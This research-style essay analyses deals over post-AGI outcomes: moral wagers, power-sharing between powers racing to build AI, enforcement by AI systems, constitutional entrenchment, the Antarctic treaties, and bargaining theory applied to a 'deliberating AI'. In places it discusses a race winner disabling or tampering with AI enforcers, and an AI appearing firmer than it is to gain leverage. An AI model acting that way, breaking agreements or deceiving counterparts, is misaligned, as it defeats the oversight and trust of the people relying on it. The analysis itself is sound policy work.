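The parties also need something to stake. They can put existing money in escrow, but most of their future wealth might arrive as a windfall, such as a government's distribution of claims to stars. Escrow can't hold wealth that nobody has yet, and Forethought doubts that common-law courts would enforce a promise to hand over such a windfall.

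Forethought calculates the gains from a similar wager on totalism, the view that the better outcome is the one with more total wellbeing. Ava and Ben think there is a 10% chance that totalism is correct, and each expects to have 50 units either way. Ben values a unit equally in both cases, but Ava thinks a unit does 100 times as much good if totalism is correct. Ben agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if totalism is correct, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers if it is not. His expected value rises from 50 to 50.4, and hers from 545 to about 1,040.

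If the model decides in favor of totalism, Ben is left with nothing and has a motive to undo the deal. He accepted a 10% chance of this result, so he can't object that he was unlucky, but he might object that the model reasoned badly or that he hadn't understood what he could do with 50 units. Forethought takes the second objection seriously, since people may sell claims to vast future resources before they can imagine a use for them.

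The same reflection might also convince Ben that totalism is correct. He would then value his units as Ava does, and by that measure the wager cut the expected value of his holdings from 545 to 50.4. But he might not want the units back, because Ava will spend them on what he now thinks matters. He would have reason to object only if he thought she would spend them badly or he wanted to do the good himself.

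In the wager on moral realism, Ava could have a different complaint. She agreed to give Ben resources if reflection went against realism, because she expected to care less about doing good in that case. If she then finds that she cares just as much about other people's suffering without moral facts, she has given up the resources in a case where she still wants them. Unlike the result of an ordinary bet, the reflection that decides this wager may also change what Ava and Ben value, and therefore whether they think the wager was a good one.

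### Regret and mistake

Forethought separates two reasons for wanting to undo an agreement. A party has ex post regret if it wishes it had not signed once it knows the result. Whichever party the agreement leaves worse off has this regret, and both sides expected when they signed that one of them would. An ex ante mistake is a flaw in the original decision that a wiser or better-informed party could recognize without considering the outcome. In a power-sharing agreement, the winner of the race has ex post regret because it has to share power.

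Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s as a warning about ill-informed early deals. The government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, and they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. A few insiders ended up with much of the wealth. Someone who sold a voucher without understanding it has a stronger complaint than someone who understood it and guessed wrongly about its future price.

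A race winner may find it hard to apply this distinction honestly, because it keeps 5,000 units if it decides that the agreement was a mistake. It can reach that conclusion without lying. Two governments that agreed in haste will have made some errors, and a winner that looks only for errors that excuse it from sharing will probably find one.

Winning is also evidence about what the odds were. Suppose that when the United States signed, it thought its chance of winning was probably 50%, but saw a 20% chance that the true figure was 95%. After winning, it should raise that 20% to 32%. With a 95% chance of winning, it should have refused an even split, so winning is evidence that the terms were too generous. But whether the agreement was an ex ante mistake depends on what the parties could have known when they signed, so the United States has to disregard this evidence. If it counted, winners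 would tend to conclude that they had underrated their chances.

An agent can object to a deal because its values have changed since it signed. Suppose the deliberating AI has an 80% chance of winning and accepts an even split because it thinks its values will probably turn out to be close to logarithmic. It then settles on the expansive view. By its settled values, it gave up a chance worth 8,000 units for a share worth 5,000. This isn't ex post regret, because the AI would judge the deal the same way if it had lost the race. It also didn't make an ordinary mistake, because its reasoning was sound given how little it knew about its values.

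The AI needed decades to work out its settled values, so it is unclear whether it could have known them when it signed. If a discovery about one's own values counts as an ex ante mistake, an agent can escape any early agreement by deliberating until it reaches values that conflict with the agreement, and rivals will have little reason to sign. If it doesn't count, the AI has to honour a deal it now thinks it should never have made.

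The timing of a complaint about the agreement is some evidence of its honesty. Before anyone has won, either side could lose thousands of units by cancelling an even split, so a party that asks to cancel probably sees a real flaw. After the race, the winner loses nothing by complaining. To test its own motives, it can ask whether it would want to cancel for the same reason if it had lost. The answer would be no if its reason is that the terms were too generous to the loser, but yes if it has discovered that the enforcement system could kill everyone. This test can help a winner that wants to be honest, but its rival can't see whether it answered truthfully.

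### Holding the winner to the agreement

One of Forethought's proposals would prevent either side from winning. The two powers would grow in proportion and retaliate against small breaches before they became large. This would require that each side could observe the other's capabilities and that no single breach could be decisive. Nuclear arms-control treaties similarly relied on satellites and inspections, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that each side would remain vulnerable to the other.

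Both sides would also need to care enough about the future. Let c be the value of each period of cooperation, d the value of a breach in the period when it happens, and n the value of each later period. If a party gives the next period δ times the weight of the present one, it does better to cooperate when

$$\frac{c}{1-\delta} \ge d+\frac{\delta n}{1-\delta}$$

Retaliation normally makes n smaller than c, so a power that cares more about the future has more reason to cooperate. But a power that seized a decisive advantage would get more than c in every later period, so the more it cared about the future, the more it would gain by breaking the agreement. Forethought concedes that a power might build up the key technologies in secret. While the balance lasts, however, it can restrain a power that has come to dislike the agreement but still wants to avoid retaliation.

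A power could also install AI systems that enforce the terms against the power itself, and they could do so by threatening to destroy some of its resources. Forethought compares these systems with the Soviet Dead Hand, but expects they could meet a small breach with a small response. The winner in the example would gain 5,000 units by keeping everything, so the systems must be able to destroy more than 5,000 units to deter it.

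This penalty would still work after some changes of values that would defeat the bet made by Schelling's house buyer. A race winner that lost more than 5,000 units would end up with less than if it had shared, so the penalty should deter any power that prefers more resources to fewer, whatever it wants them for. It might not deter a power that had decided its rival must get nothing.

Each side would have to verify that the other's system did what its builder claimed, which Forethought thinks could be difficult. The winner might also be able to disable a system it had installed when its AI was much weaker. If nobody could disable the system, it would keep enforcing the agreement even if both sides later found a serious mistake in it.

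The powers could instead build an enforcer together, such as an impartial military force controlled by jointly designed AI systems. Forethought notes that a world police force strong enough to enforce a treaty would be worth seizing, but thinks that jointly designed AI systems could in principle resist tampering and be easy to verify. The powers could also become dependent on each other by merging some of their functions, as European states gradually did with trade policy and currency. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mix of these approaches could work, but adds that leaders may find the most promising ones too strange or untested to use.

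OscarD, commenting on finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a summary of Forethought's proposal, suggested that the United States and China build a single superintelligence instead of dividing the future between them. They could agree on a process of moral reflection and let the AI act on the conclusions. Each side presumably believes its own outlook is right, so each would expect the process to favour it.

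Under this arrangement there is no winner who could break its word, but both sides are betting on how the reflection turns out. The side whose outlook fared badly would have a strong motive to claim that the process was flawed, though it could do little if the AI was already in charge. Michael Dickens replied that if the two powers were willing to cooperate on superintelligence, he would much prefer that they agree not to build it until there was broad consensus on how to do so safely.

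### Renegotiating in stages

The parties could instead begin with an agreement that covers only resources likely to be useful within 20 years, and negotiate over the rest towards the end of that period. Some constitutional clauses have an expiry date, which similarly limits how long a later generation must live with a decision it dislikes. A temporary or partial agreement is useful to a party that doesn't know how its values will develop. But whichever side is stronger at the next negotiation will get better terms, and Forethought warns that the parties may race to be that side, which could cause the first agreement to collapse.

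Forethought's precedent is *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959). Forethought argues that the signatories provided for a review after 30 years partly because they didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would prove to be, and that this provision arguably made the treaty possible. However, the treaty permits a review rather than scheduling one. Any of the consultative parties, the countries entitled to take part in its regular meetings, can call a review conference once 30 years have passed. A majority at the conference can approve an amendment, but every consultative party must ratify it, so a dissatisfied country has no guarantee of new terms. If the amendment has not taken effect within two years, any party may give notice of withdrawal and leave two years later.

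The Antarctic Treaty also reduces the incentive to build up a stronger position before a review, because nothing a country does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can support a territorial claim there. Two powers in an AI race would find this hard to copy, because their bargaining strength would come from what their AI could do rather than from a legal claim.

The treaty's parties later tried to make an early deal about Antarctica's minerals. *U.S. Involvement in Antarctica and the Origin of the Minerals Convention*, a chapter of a 1989 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, explains that the treaty did not mention mining because the need was not urgent in 1959 and the negotiators knew how hard a fuller agreement would be. In 1981 the consultative parties decided to negotiate a minerals agreement, partly because they thought agreement was much more likely before anyone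 made a major discovery. They finished it in 1988, and it would have allowed mining under careful regulation.

The agreement on Antarctic mining never came into force. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016) describes a "rapid change in thinking" in which Australia, joined by France, rejected the agreement and pushed for environmental protection instead. In 1991 the parties signed a protocol that bans mining indefinitely. This looks more like a change of values than regret from a country that stood to lose by the agreement, since no country had yet found riches it would have to share.

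The parties could easily abandon the 1988 agreement because it had not taken effect, but they made the ban much harder to undo. From 2048 a consultative party may request a review, but a change to the ban can take effect only if all 26 countries that adopted the protocol as consultative parties accept it. However, Antarctica is only a limited guide to an AI race, because none of these countries could have seized the whole continent and ignored the others.

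### Voiding clauses and limits on stakes

Ava and Ben could let a future AI model cancel their wager if it finds that the deal was poorly conceived when they made it. Courts release people from contracts on grounds such as duress, mistake or grossly unfair terms, but rarely for poor judgement alone. Forethought suggests that a model both parties accept could apply a broader standard, and calls such voluntary clauses an easy win.

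The clause takes the decision away from the party that gains by claiming a mistake. But Ava and Ben still have to tell the model whether a change in their values counts as a mistake, and choose a model that neither can influence. They might find one from a developer with no stake in the result. Two powers in a race would find this harder, because the winner might control every model capable of judging the dispute.

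In the power-sharing example, the agreement could still be worth making even if the model often ruled wrongly. Suppose the model wrongly cancels an even split half the time, whichever side has won, and the winner then keeps everything. If each side is equally likely to win, the agreement is still worth as much to each as a guaranteed 707 units, compared with 100 for racing.

Bias would do more harm. If the model cancelled the agreement whenever the United States won but never when China won, China would have to share after winning and would be left with 1 unit after losing. The agreement would be worth 1.85 to China on the logarithmic scale, less than the 2 it could expect from racing, so China would refuse to sign.

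In the discussion under finm's summary, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that the parties agree only on general principles of exchange and trust wiser future actors to interpret them fairly. With fewer specific terms, a later agent would have less to call mistaken, but its rival would also have less to rely on. The people or AI systems interpreting the principles might also be the winner's own successors, whom the critic in the arms-race debate did not trust to share.

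Forethought thinks it may be more robust to cap what people can stake, for example at 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. The cap limits the loss from a bad decision without anyone having to judge whether it was an honest mistake. In a large market, Ava could stake all 50 of the units she would have if totalism is false and receive another 450 if it is true. This would raise her expected impact from 545 to 5,000, but she would have a 90% chance of ending up with nothing. If she could stake only 5 units, she would receive another 45 if totalism is true. Her expected impact would still rise to about 990, and she could lose no more than 5 units.

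Forethought proposes the cap for individuals, but a similar limit could help two powers in a race. If each side promises the other a tenth of the prize should it win, the winner keeps 9,000 units and the loser gets 1,000. When both are equally likely to win and value resources logarithmically, this deal is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 3,000 units. That is less than the 5,000 from an even split but thirty times what racing without a deal is worth. The winner would also gain only 1,000 units by breaking its promise, compared with 5,000 under an even split.

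The smaller promise also suits the deliberating AI with its 80% chance of winning. If it turns out to have logarithmic values, promising a tenth is worth about 5,800 guaranteed units to it, compared with 5,000 for an even split and 1,585 for racing. If it settles on the expansive view, promising a tenth is worth 7,400 units on average, compared with 8,000 for racing. It would still think it should never have signed, but it would count the loss as 600 units instead of the 3,000 it would have lost under an even split.

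## Bargains protected from amendment in the United States Constitution

The delegates who wrote the United States Constitution in 1787 had to strike bargains on questions that their society had not settled, and they wanted some of those bargains to survive later changes of opinion. Article V usually requires two thirds of both houses of Congress to propose an amendment and three quarters of the states to ratify it, but the delegates exempted some bargains from this procedure. Until 1808, no amendment could change the clause that stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves. No amendment may deprive a state of its equal vote in the Senate without its consent.

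### The slave trade until 1808

Delegates from South Carolina and Georgia said that their states would not join a union that could stop them from importing slaves. The New England states, which had large merchant fleets, wanted Congress to be able to regulate shipping by a simple majority, while many southern delegates wanted to require two thirds. In August each side gave way. A committee proposed to protect the slave trade until 1800, and Charles Cotesworth Pinckney of South Carolina got the date moved to 1808. James Madison objected that twenty years would do all the harm anyone could fear from the trade. In September John Rutledge, also of South Carolina, said he could never agree to let states without slaves amend the clause away, so the convention protected it from amendment in Article V.

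Congress kept to the clause for the whole period, although many of its members disliked the slave trade. When Quakers and the Pennsylvania Abolition Society petitioned against slavery in 1790, the House of Representatives declared that Congress could not ban the import of slaves before 1808. In 1794 Congress forbade Americans to fit out ships to carry slaves to other countries, which the clause did not prevent.

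Each state could still stop its own slave imports, and by 1798 every state had banned or suspended them. But South Carolina reopened its ports at the end of 1803 and took in about 40,000 Africans over the next four years. Several state legislatures, including those of North Carolina and Massachusetts, proposed amending the Constitution to end the slave trade at once. Article V ruled that out, and Congress did not act on the proposals.

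At the end of 1806, President Thomas Jefferson asked Congress to pass a ban on importing slaves early, so that traders would not set out on voyages they could not finish before it took effect. The House passed one by 113 votes to 5. Jefferson signed the law in March 1807, and it took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed.

The clause therefore stayed in force for its full term without the country's support. The legal barrier probably mattered most in the last few years. With 17 states in the Union, five could have blocked an ordinary amendment. But only South Carolina still allowed the trade, and even some slave states wanted to end it.

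The northern states also had a reason to keep their word. They had already received the union and the shipping powers they had bargained for, so they could expect to be better off keeping the bargain than if they had never made it, which is the comparison Gauthier's revised test requires. That calculation leaves out the enslaved Africans, who suffered most from the bargain, had no part in making it, and did not benefit from what New England gained.

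The ban is weaker evidence of a moral verdict than its timing suggests. Slaveholders in Virginia, many of whom had slaves to sell, stood to gain from higher prices once imports stopped. Slavery remained legal in the southern states until the Civil War, as did the slave trade between them. Americans had not finished deliberating in 1808, and a society never settles its values for good. The delegates chose the date because both sides could accept it. An AI that limited its bargaining rule to a fixed number of years would face the same problem, because the rule might expire long before or long after the AI finished deliberating.

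### Equal votes in the Senate

Under the Articles of Confederation, which governed the states before the Constitution, each state had one vote in Congress. Delaware's legislature forbade its delegates to the Constitutional Convention to give this up. One of them, George Read, had asked for the restriction himself, much like Schelling's agent with authority to spend $16,000 and no more. Another Delaware delegate, Gunning Bedford, warned that the small states might find a foreign ally if the large ones pressed them too hard. The convention compromised by giving each state two senators and a number of seats in the House of Representatives based on its population.

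The convention protected the states' equal vote in the Senate only two days before the delegates signed the Constitution. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Prohibition on Amendment*, Roger Sherman of Connecticut worried that three quarters of the states might abolish a small state or take away its equal vote. He proposed to protect both that vote and each state's control of its internal affairs. Madison replied that every state would then demand its own exemption, and the motion lost by eight states to three. Sherman next moved to delete Article V, but only two states supported him. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania then proposed to protect the Senate vote alone. The convention agreed without debate, which Madison attributed to "the circulating murmurs of the small States".

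Each state has two senators, whatever its population. At the first census, in 1790, Virginia had 747,610 people and Delaware 59,096, a ratio of almost 13 to 1. In 2020 California had 39.5 million and Wyoming 577,000, a ratio of about 69 to 1.

Americans could probably get around the protection legally if enough of them wanted to. The sentence in Article V does not expressly protect itself, so they might repeal it first and then change the Senate. In *America's Amoral Constitution*, the constitutional scholar Richard Albert concludes that every rule in the Constitution can be amended. The Heritage Foundation essay takes a stricter view of what cannot be amended, but leaves open whether an amendment could transfer the Senate's powers to the House or abolish the Senate.

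The framers had already bypassed a stricter rule. The Articles of Confederation required every state to agree to any change, and Rhode Island refused to send delegates to Philadelphia. So the convention wrote a new constitution that would take effect once nine states ratified it, but only among the states that did.

The states that benefit from equal votes are a more dependable obstacle. Thirteen of the 50 states can block any amendment, and the thirteen smallest have 4.4% of the population. If Senate seats were allocated by population, the 33 states with fewer people than the average would lose influence. The Senate rule would therefore be extremely hard to change even without its special protection. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* counts roughly 12,000 attempts to amend the Constitution, of which 27 have succeeded. The special protection also gives a veto to each state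 that would lose its equal vote, much as each of the 26 countries behind the Antarctic mining ban can veto a change to it.

Many of these defenders took no part in the original bargain. Thirty-seven states joined after the first thirteen, and each received two senators and the right to keep them. Wyoming, which joined in 1890, now gains more from the rule than Delaware does.

The Senate rule would probably have survived whether or not most Americans approved of it, so its survival does not show that they would choose it again. The slave-trade clause is better evidence because it expired, and Congress then had to choose whether to ban the trade.

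### How long constitutions last

A bargain written into a constitution usually ends when the constitution does. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) counted 792 constitutions across every independent state from 1789 to 2006, except the United Kingdom, which has no single written one. Countries had replaced 518 of these and suspended 82, and 192 were still in force.

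A change counted as an amendment if the country followed the procedure in its existing constitution, and as a replacement if it did not. Replacements usually altered much more. Across 92 features of the texts, a constitution after a year of amendments had a correlation of 0.98 with the earlier version, compared with 0.53 for a replacement and its predecessor.

Constitutions lasted 17 years on average. The average was 32 years in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. Elkins and colleagues estimated that only 19% of constitutions reach age 50 and that half are gone by 18, a figure their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), put at 19. Albert told Leviton in *Made to Be Broken* that constitutions last longer in democracies, about 43 years on average.

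The slave-trade clause ran its full course, nineteen years from the start of the new government in 1789, but by these figures about half of all constitutions don't last that long. A protected clause in a typical constitution may therefore disappear before anyone learns whether the country would have kept it.

The American clauses are thus a selected sample, because we can see what becomes of a long promise only if the constitution containing it survives. In 2014 The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* reported Ginsburg and Melton's finding that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had reached the age of 100. That count makes survival look even rarer than it is, since most of the others were adopted too recently to have reached that age. But the United States is still exceptional, so its two clauses can't show how often such promises hold.

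### Whether ease of amendment helps

Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions last longer when they are easier to amend. They estimated how readily each country's procedure allowed amendments, controlling for other things that affect how often countries amend, such as wars and coups. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend.

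Their explanation starts with a leader who wants to do something the constitution forbids. If the leader can amend it or get a court to reinterpret it, the rest of the document survives. If not, the leader may discard all of it. Brazil's constitution of 1934 barred President Getúlio Vargas from standing again in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. Later presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia who also wanted more time in office had their constitutions amended instead.

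Bolivia carried rigidity further in 1828 with a constitution that allowed no amendments until 1838. It adopted a new one in 1831.

These cases make the finding less encouraging for anyone who wants a particular bargain to last. The Brazilian constitution that was amended survived, but its original limit on re-election was changed. Easy amendment protects a constitution partly by allowing its terms to change. A rule that the deliberating AI could revise might keep it from abandoning a whole agreement, but the rival would want to know which terms the AI could change.

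Later work has cast doubt on how much the written procedure matters. Ginsburg and Melton, in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), found that it predicts constitutional change less well than "amendment culture", a country's general willingness to amend, which they measured by its past rate of amendment. Two countries with the same rules may behave differently if one has a dominant party and the other has many small parties that seldom agree. *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016) contrasts this with the earlier confidence of Elkins and colleagues that designers could make constitutions last. It also reports that Epstein and Martin had severely criticized their statistical methods.

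George Tsebelis argues in the introduction to his book *Changing the Rules* that more rigid procedures do affect how often democracies amend their constitutions. This dispute is about how often constitutions are amended rather than how long they last, so neither side directly tests the gap between 70% and 13%. But that gap depends on an estimate of how easy each procedure makes amendment, and if the procedure is a poor guide to that, the size of the gap is doubtful too.

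The broader claim that constitutions need some way to adapt has better support. *Replacing and Amending Constitutions*, a study of Latin America, found that countries tend to replace a constitution when political actors cannot change it by amendment or judicial interpretation. Frequent crises and constitutions that concentrate power also make replacement more likely.

A country may also keep a constitution for decades without obeying it. *Can new constitutions tighten the reins?*, by Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt, covers 175 countries since 1900 and finds that governments complied more with their constitutions after adopting new ones, even though the new ones tended to constrain them more. Amendments had no significant effect. New constitutions may improve compliance because citizens know and value a constitution they have just debated, so governments risk more by violating it. If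 so, adopting a rule afresh may secure more compliance than preserving an old one.

### Whether a society can bind itself

The political theorist Jon Elster gave the best-known account of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens but knows that their song would lure him to his death, so he tells his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him. Elster suggested that a society could use a constitution in a similar way, to keep itself from acting on a later impulse. He already saw the difficulty that each generation would like to bind its successors without being bound by its predecessors.

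Jefferson had wanted to spare later generations this burden. Elkins and colleagues recount in the introduction to their book that he told Madison the dead should not govern the living, and used life expectancy tables to propose that constitutions expire after nineteen years. They estimate that about half of all constitutions have ended within that time without any such rule.

In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster largely withdrew the comparison between a constitution and Ulysses' ropes. He now thought that people who write constitutions often try to bind others. He also doubted that a constitution could bind a society as a rope binds a man, because the courts and armies that would enforce it are part of the society. Elkins and colleagues similarly argue that a constitution has no outside enforcer, so it works only if enough people, especially among the elite, agree on what counts as a violation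 and expect one another to resist it.

The two clauses of 1787 fit Elster's later view. South Carolina was restraining Congress, not its own future desire to ban the slave trade, since it remained free to ban the trade itself. Delaware likewise wanted protection from Virginia. Unlike Ulysses, who needs nothing from the Sirens and owes them nothing, each side accepted limits on itself in exchange for something from the others, as two powers would if they promised to share the gains of an AI race.

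Jeremy Waldron presses the objection further in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Unlike a person binding himself, a majority that entrenches a rule also binds the people who voted against it and people not yet born. A later majority that wants to repeal the rule is also unlike Ulysses under the spell of the Sirens' song, because it may have thought carefully and reached a different view. People already disagreed about the rule when it was adopted, and entrenching it gives one side a lasting advantage.

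Waldron also gives an example of one person binding herself. A woman long torn between different views of religion chooses a strict faith. She locks up her theology library and gives a friend the key, asking the friend never to return it. Months later her doubts come back, and she asks for the key. By refusing, the friend would side with the woman's earlier self against her later self on a question about which either might be right.

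The Ulysses example is closer to the deliberating AI than the history of the Senate is. The AI may remain a single agent throughout, in which case nobody can object that one group is binding another. It may also be able to hard-code its rule so that enforcing it requires nobody's cooperation. But Ulysses ties himself up because he expects his judgement to get worse, whereas the AI deliberates because it expects its judgement to improve, so it can't justify binding its later self in the same way. If the AI has a good reason to keep the rule after its values change, it is more likely to be that the other party gave something up in reliance on the rule, as New England and South Carolina each did in 1787.

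## Dividing a resource with a bargainer who may be unable to back down

A rival will concede to an agent's rule only if it thinks the agent is likely enough to keep it, but it doesn't need to be certain. In the game of Chicken, a driver should swerve if he thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that his opponent has thrown away her steering wheel. A similar calculation shows how credible a bargaining rule must be, and how much of that credibility must come from hard-coding rather than from the agent's willingness to keep the rule.

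### An illustrative example

In an example with made-up numbers, an agent and a rival have to divide 100 units of a resource, and both value every unit equally. The agent's rule is to refuse anything less than 50. The rival can accept 50 or demand 70. If the rival demands 70, it gets 70 and the agent gets 30 if the agent abandons its rule, but they fight and both get nothing if the agent follows it.

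Let q be the chance that the rule holds. Demanding 70 is worth 70(1 − q) to the rival, which is more than 50 only if q is below 2/7, or about 29%. The rule therefore deters this rival even if it has a 70% chance of not holding.

The rule can hold because the agent is unable to change it, or because the agent is free to change it and decides not to. If h is the chance that the rule can't be changed, and p is the chance that a free agent with settled values keeps it, then

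$$q = h + (1-h)\,p$$

If p is 0.2, the agent would probably abandon its rule on reflection, but it can still deter the rival if h is at least about 0.11, meaning the rival sees about one chance in nine that the agent has no choice. If the settled agent were sure to abandon the rule, h would have to be 0.29. If it would keep the rule at least 29% of the time, it would need no hard-coding.

A greedier rule needs more credibility, because it leaves the rival less to lose by challenging it:

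| The rule refuses less than | Chance of holding needed to deter a demand for 70 | Hard-coding needed if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 14% | none |
| 50 | 29% | 11% |
| 60 | 43% | 29% |
| 70 | 57% | 46% |

The last column probably understates the difference, since a settled agent is less likely to go to war for 70 units than for 40.

### Rivals that demand 70 regardless

Some rivals may demand 70 whatever the agent's rule is, like the stubborn drivers in Chicken. Let c be the chance of meeting one, and compare the rule with always conceding, which gives the agent 30. Once q is at least 2/7, an ordinary rival accepts 50, so the rule gains the agent 20 units. Against a stubborn rival, the rule loses 30 units if it holds and nothing if it gives way. On average the rule pays if

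$$20(1-c) > 30\,c\,q$$

The value of c must be below 0.4 if the rule is certain to hold, but only below 0.7 if it holds with probability q = 2/7. Raising q above 2/7 gains nothing more from ordinary rivals, who already give way at that level. It also leads to more wars with stubborn rivals, so an agent that could set q exactly would choose 2/7.

In practice it should aim for a q above 2/7, because some rivals will misjudge q. Suppose one rival in ten is stubborn. The rule then gains 17.1 units on average at q = 2/7, 16.5 at q = 1/2 and 15 at q = 1, so a margin of safety reduces the gain only a little. But if q is exactly 2/7 and a fifth of the ordinary rivals underestimate it and demand 70, the gain falls to 12. A very firm rule greatly reduces the gain only when stubborn rivals are common.

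The example also limits the rival to a single harsher demand. If the agent would accept any split whenever its rule failed, the rival could demand all 100 units, and the rule would need to hold at least half the time to deter that demand.

Hard-coding has another drawback that the averages don't show. With p = 0.2 and h just high enough, the rule holds 29% of the time, and in three out of ten of those cases it holds against the settled agent's wishes. The agent would have avoided the wars in those cases if it could.

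An agent that meets many rivals can't treat q as an independent chance in each bargain, because it settles its values only once. Later rivals learn from the first challenge whether they can demand 70. They can if the rule gives way, but not if it holds and the agent doesn't change again. Because the first challenge affects every later bargain, the agent has a reason to appear firmer than it is.

### When both sides may be stuck

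So far, the rival has known the agent's rule before choosing its demand. When both sides make demands at the same time, each hoping the other will have to back down, they may end up with nothing. Crawford (1982) was the first to model this formally, in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*. Two bargainers announce their demands without knowing how much they would lose by backing down. Each then learns its own loss, but not the other's, and decides whether to stick to its demand. Crawford found that when a large loss is unlikely, every equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own) carries some risk of impasse.

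*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) reproduces the result that weak commitments cause more trouble than strong ones, using a simpler model that makes the reason easier to see. In this model, each side loses either nothing by backing down or more than the whole resource is worth. If both back down, each takes what the other offered, and they split whatever remains.

Suppose each side has a 20% chance of being stuck with its demand, and both plan to demand half. If one side demands 60% instead, it gets 60% when only it is stuck, and 55% when both are free to back down. Both are stuck only 4% of the time, so the higher demand yields 52.8% on average. But the other side can reason the same way. In one equilibrium both demand 60%, and each gets 48% on average, because both get nothing in the 4% of cases where neither can back down.

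If each side had an 80% chance of being stuck, the same move would lead to impasse 64% of the time, so both could settle for half. Dutta shows that some risk of impasse is unavoidable whenever the chance of being stuck is below one half. A high chance of being stuck doesn't guarantee agreement, because another equilibrium always exists in which both sides demand too much.

An earlier model by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen, which Dutta discusses, gives a bleaker result. Each bargainer uses a device that holds it to its demand with a fixed probability and otherwise forces it to back down. Since the size of a demand doesn't affect whether the device holds, both sides demand the whole resource. If each device holds nine times in ten, both hold 81% of the time, and the bargainers reach an impasse.

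Dutta objects that it is unclear why a bargainer would have to back down regardless of what the other side did. A bargainer that would lose little by backing down should still stick to its demand if it sees its opponent backing down. Dutta also argues that the chance of backing down should depend on the demands. A bargainer that asks for more leaves its opponent less to accept, so the opponent is more likely to refuse.

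The worked example shows how much this matters. In the table below, the first column of averages assumes that the agent's rule holds 20% of the time, whatever the rival demands. The second assumes that the agent can break its rule but incurs a penalty if it does, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50 units. Neither side knows the penalty when the rival makes its demand. The agent gives way only if the share the rival leaves it is worth more than the penalty.

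| Rival's demand | Rival's average if the rule holds 20% of the time | Rival's average if the penalty is between 0 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 48 | 48 |
| 70 | 56 | 42 |
| 90 | 72 | 18 |

The rival does better by making a very large demand when the chance of holding is fixed, but it can't do better than 50 with the uncertain penalty.

Dutta finds that this effect can eliminate the risk of impasse. He lets the costs of backing down take any value in a range and assumes that both sides learn them almost exactly after making their demands. The two sides then never reach an impasse if they face the same cost, or if their costs are independent and high costs are likely enough.

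Which model fits the deliberating AI depends on what keeps it to its rule. A lock that may fail for technical reasons is like Ellingsen and Miettinen's device, because its failure doesn't depend on how harsh the rival's terms are. A settled AI that chooses whether to keep its rule is more like Dutta's bargainer, because it gains less by giving way when the rival leaves it less. But if the AI abandons the rule because it has come to think fighting is wrong whatever is at stake, its decision no longer depends on the rival's terms, and the rival again has reason to ask for everything.

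In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta (2023) studies bargainers who can make new demands if neither gives way. Backing down carries a penalty that grows with the size of the concession, and each side knows the other's penalties from the start. If the two can always drop a plan that would leave both worse off, they agree at once. As the penalties become very high, their agreement approaches the Kalai solution (distinct from the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution), which divides the gains in a fixed proportion. That proportion depends on each side's patience and penalties for conceding. In other equilibria, both sides open with extreme demands and soften them over time, which delays agreement.

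A commitment may also wear off. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), each bargainer's commitment lapses at a random time, after which the bargainer can commit again. The two begin with incompatible demands and agree when one side's commitment lapses. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse faster. A rule that lasts only until an AI finishes deliberating is similar, except that a rival may be able to predict when the rule will end.

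### Pretending to be stubborn

A rival that demands 70 may be unable to accept less, or it may only want the agent to think so. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) bases a theory of bargaining on this pretense. Each side has some chance of being obstinate, meaning that it always demands a fixed share and never accepts less. A bargainer that isn't obstinate can concede, and it values a share less the later it receives it. It still pretends to be obstinate, so the two sides wait for each other to give in.

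Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, a survey of this literature, set out how the waiting proceeds. After the opening moment, each side concedes at a steady rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and giving in. If side i discounts the future at rate r and the two demand shares α, side j concedes at the rate

$$\lambda_j=\frac{r_i(1-\alpha_j)}{\alpha_i+\alpha_j-1}$$

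The numerator is what side i loses by waiting to accept j's offer, and the denominator is what i gains if j gives in first.

Suppose the agent demands 50 of 100 units, the rival demands 70, and both discount the future at 10% a year. By waiting, the rival gives up interest on the agent's offer of 50, or 5 units a year, for a chance to gain 20 more. It will wait only if the agent is conceding at a rate of at least 25% a year. The agent gives up only 3 units a year by refusing the rival's offer of 30, and it also stands to gain 20, so it will wait if the rival is conceding at a rate of at least 15% a year.

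If neither side has given in after several years, the agent that concedes at the faster rate therefore looks more likely to be obstinate than its rival. But the rival would concede at once if it became sure that the agent was obstinate, so the two reputations for obstinacy must reach certainty at the same time. For this to happen, the rival must concede with some probability at the start. If it doesn't concede then, observers have more reason to think it obstinate.

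If each side has a 10% chance of being obstinate, the rival gives in at the start 60% of the time, and an agent that is free to back down can expect 42 units. If the chance is only 1 in 1,000, the rival gives in at the start 94% of the time and the agent can expect nearly 49. Because the agent demands less than its rival, it builds a reputation for obstinacy faster. This advantage matters more when obstinacy is less likely, since each side then takes longer to become certain that the other is obstinate. Had both demanded 60 with a 10% chance of being obstinate, each could have expected only 40, and delay would have wasted the remaining 20.

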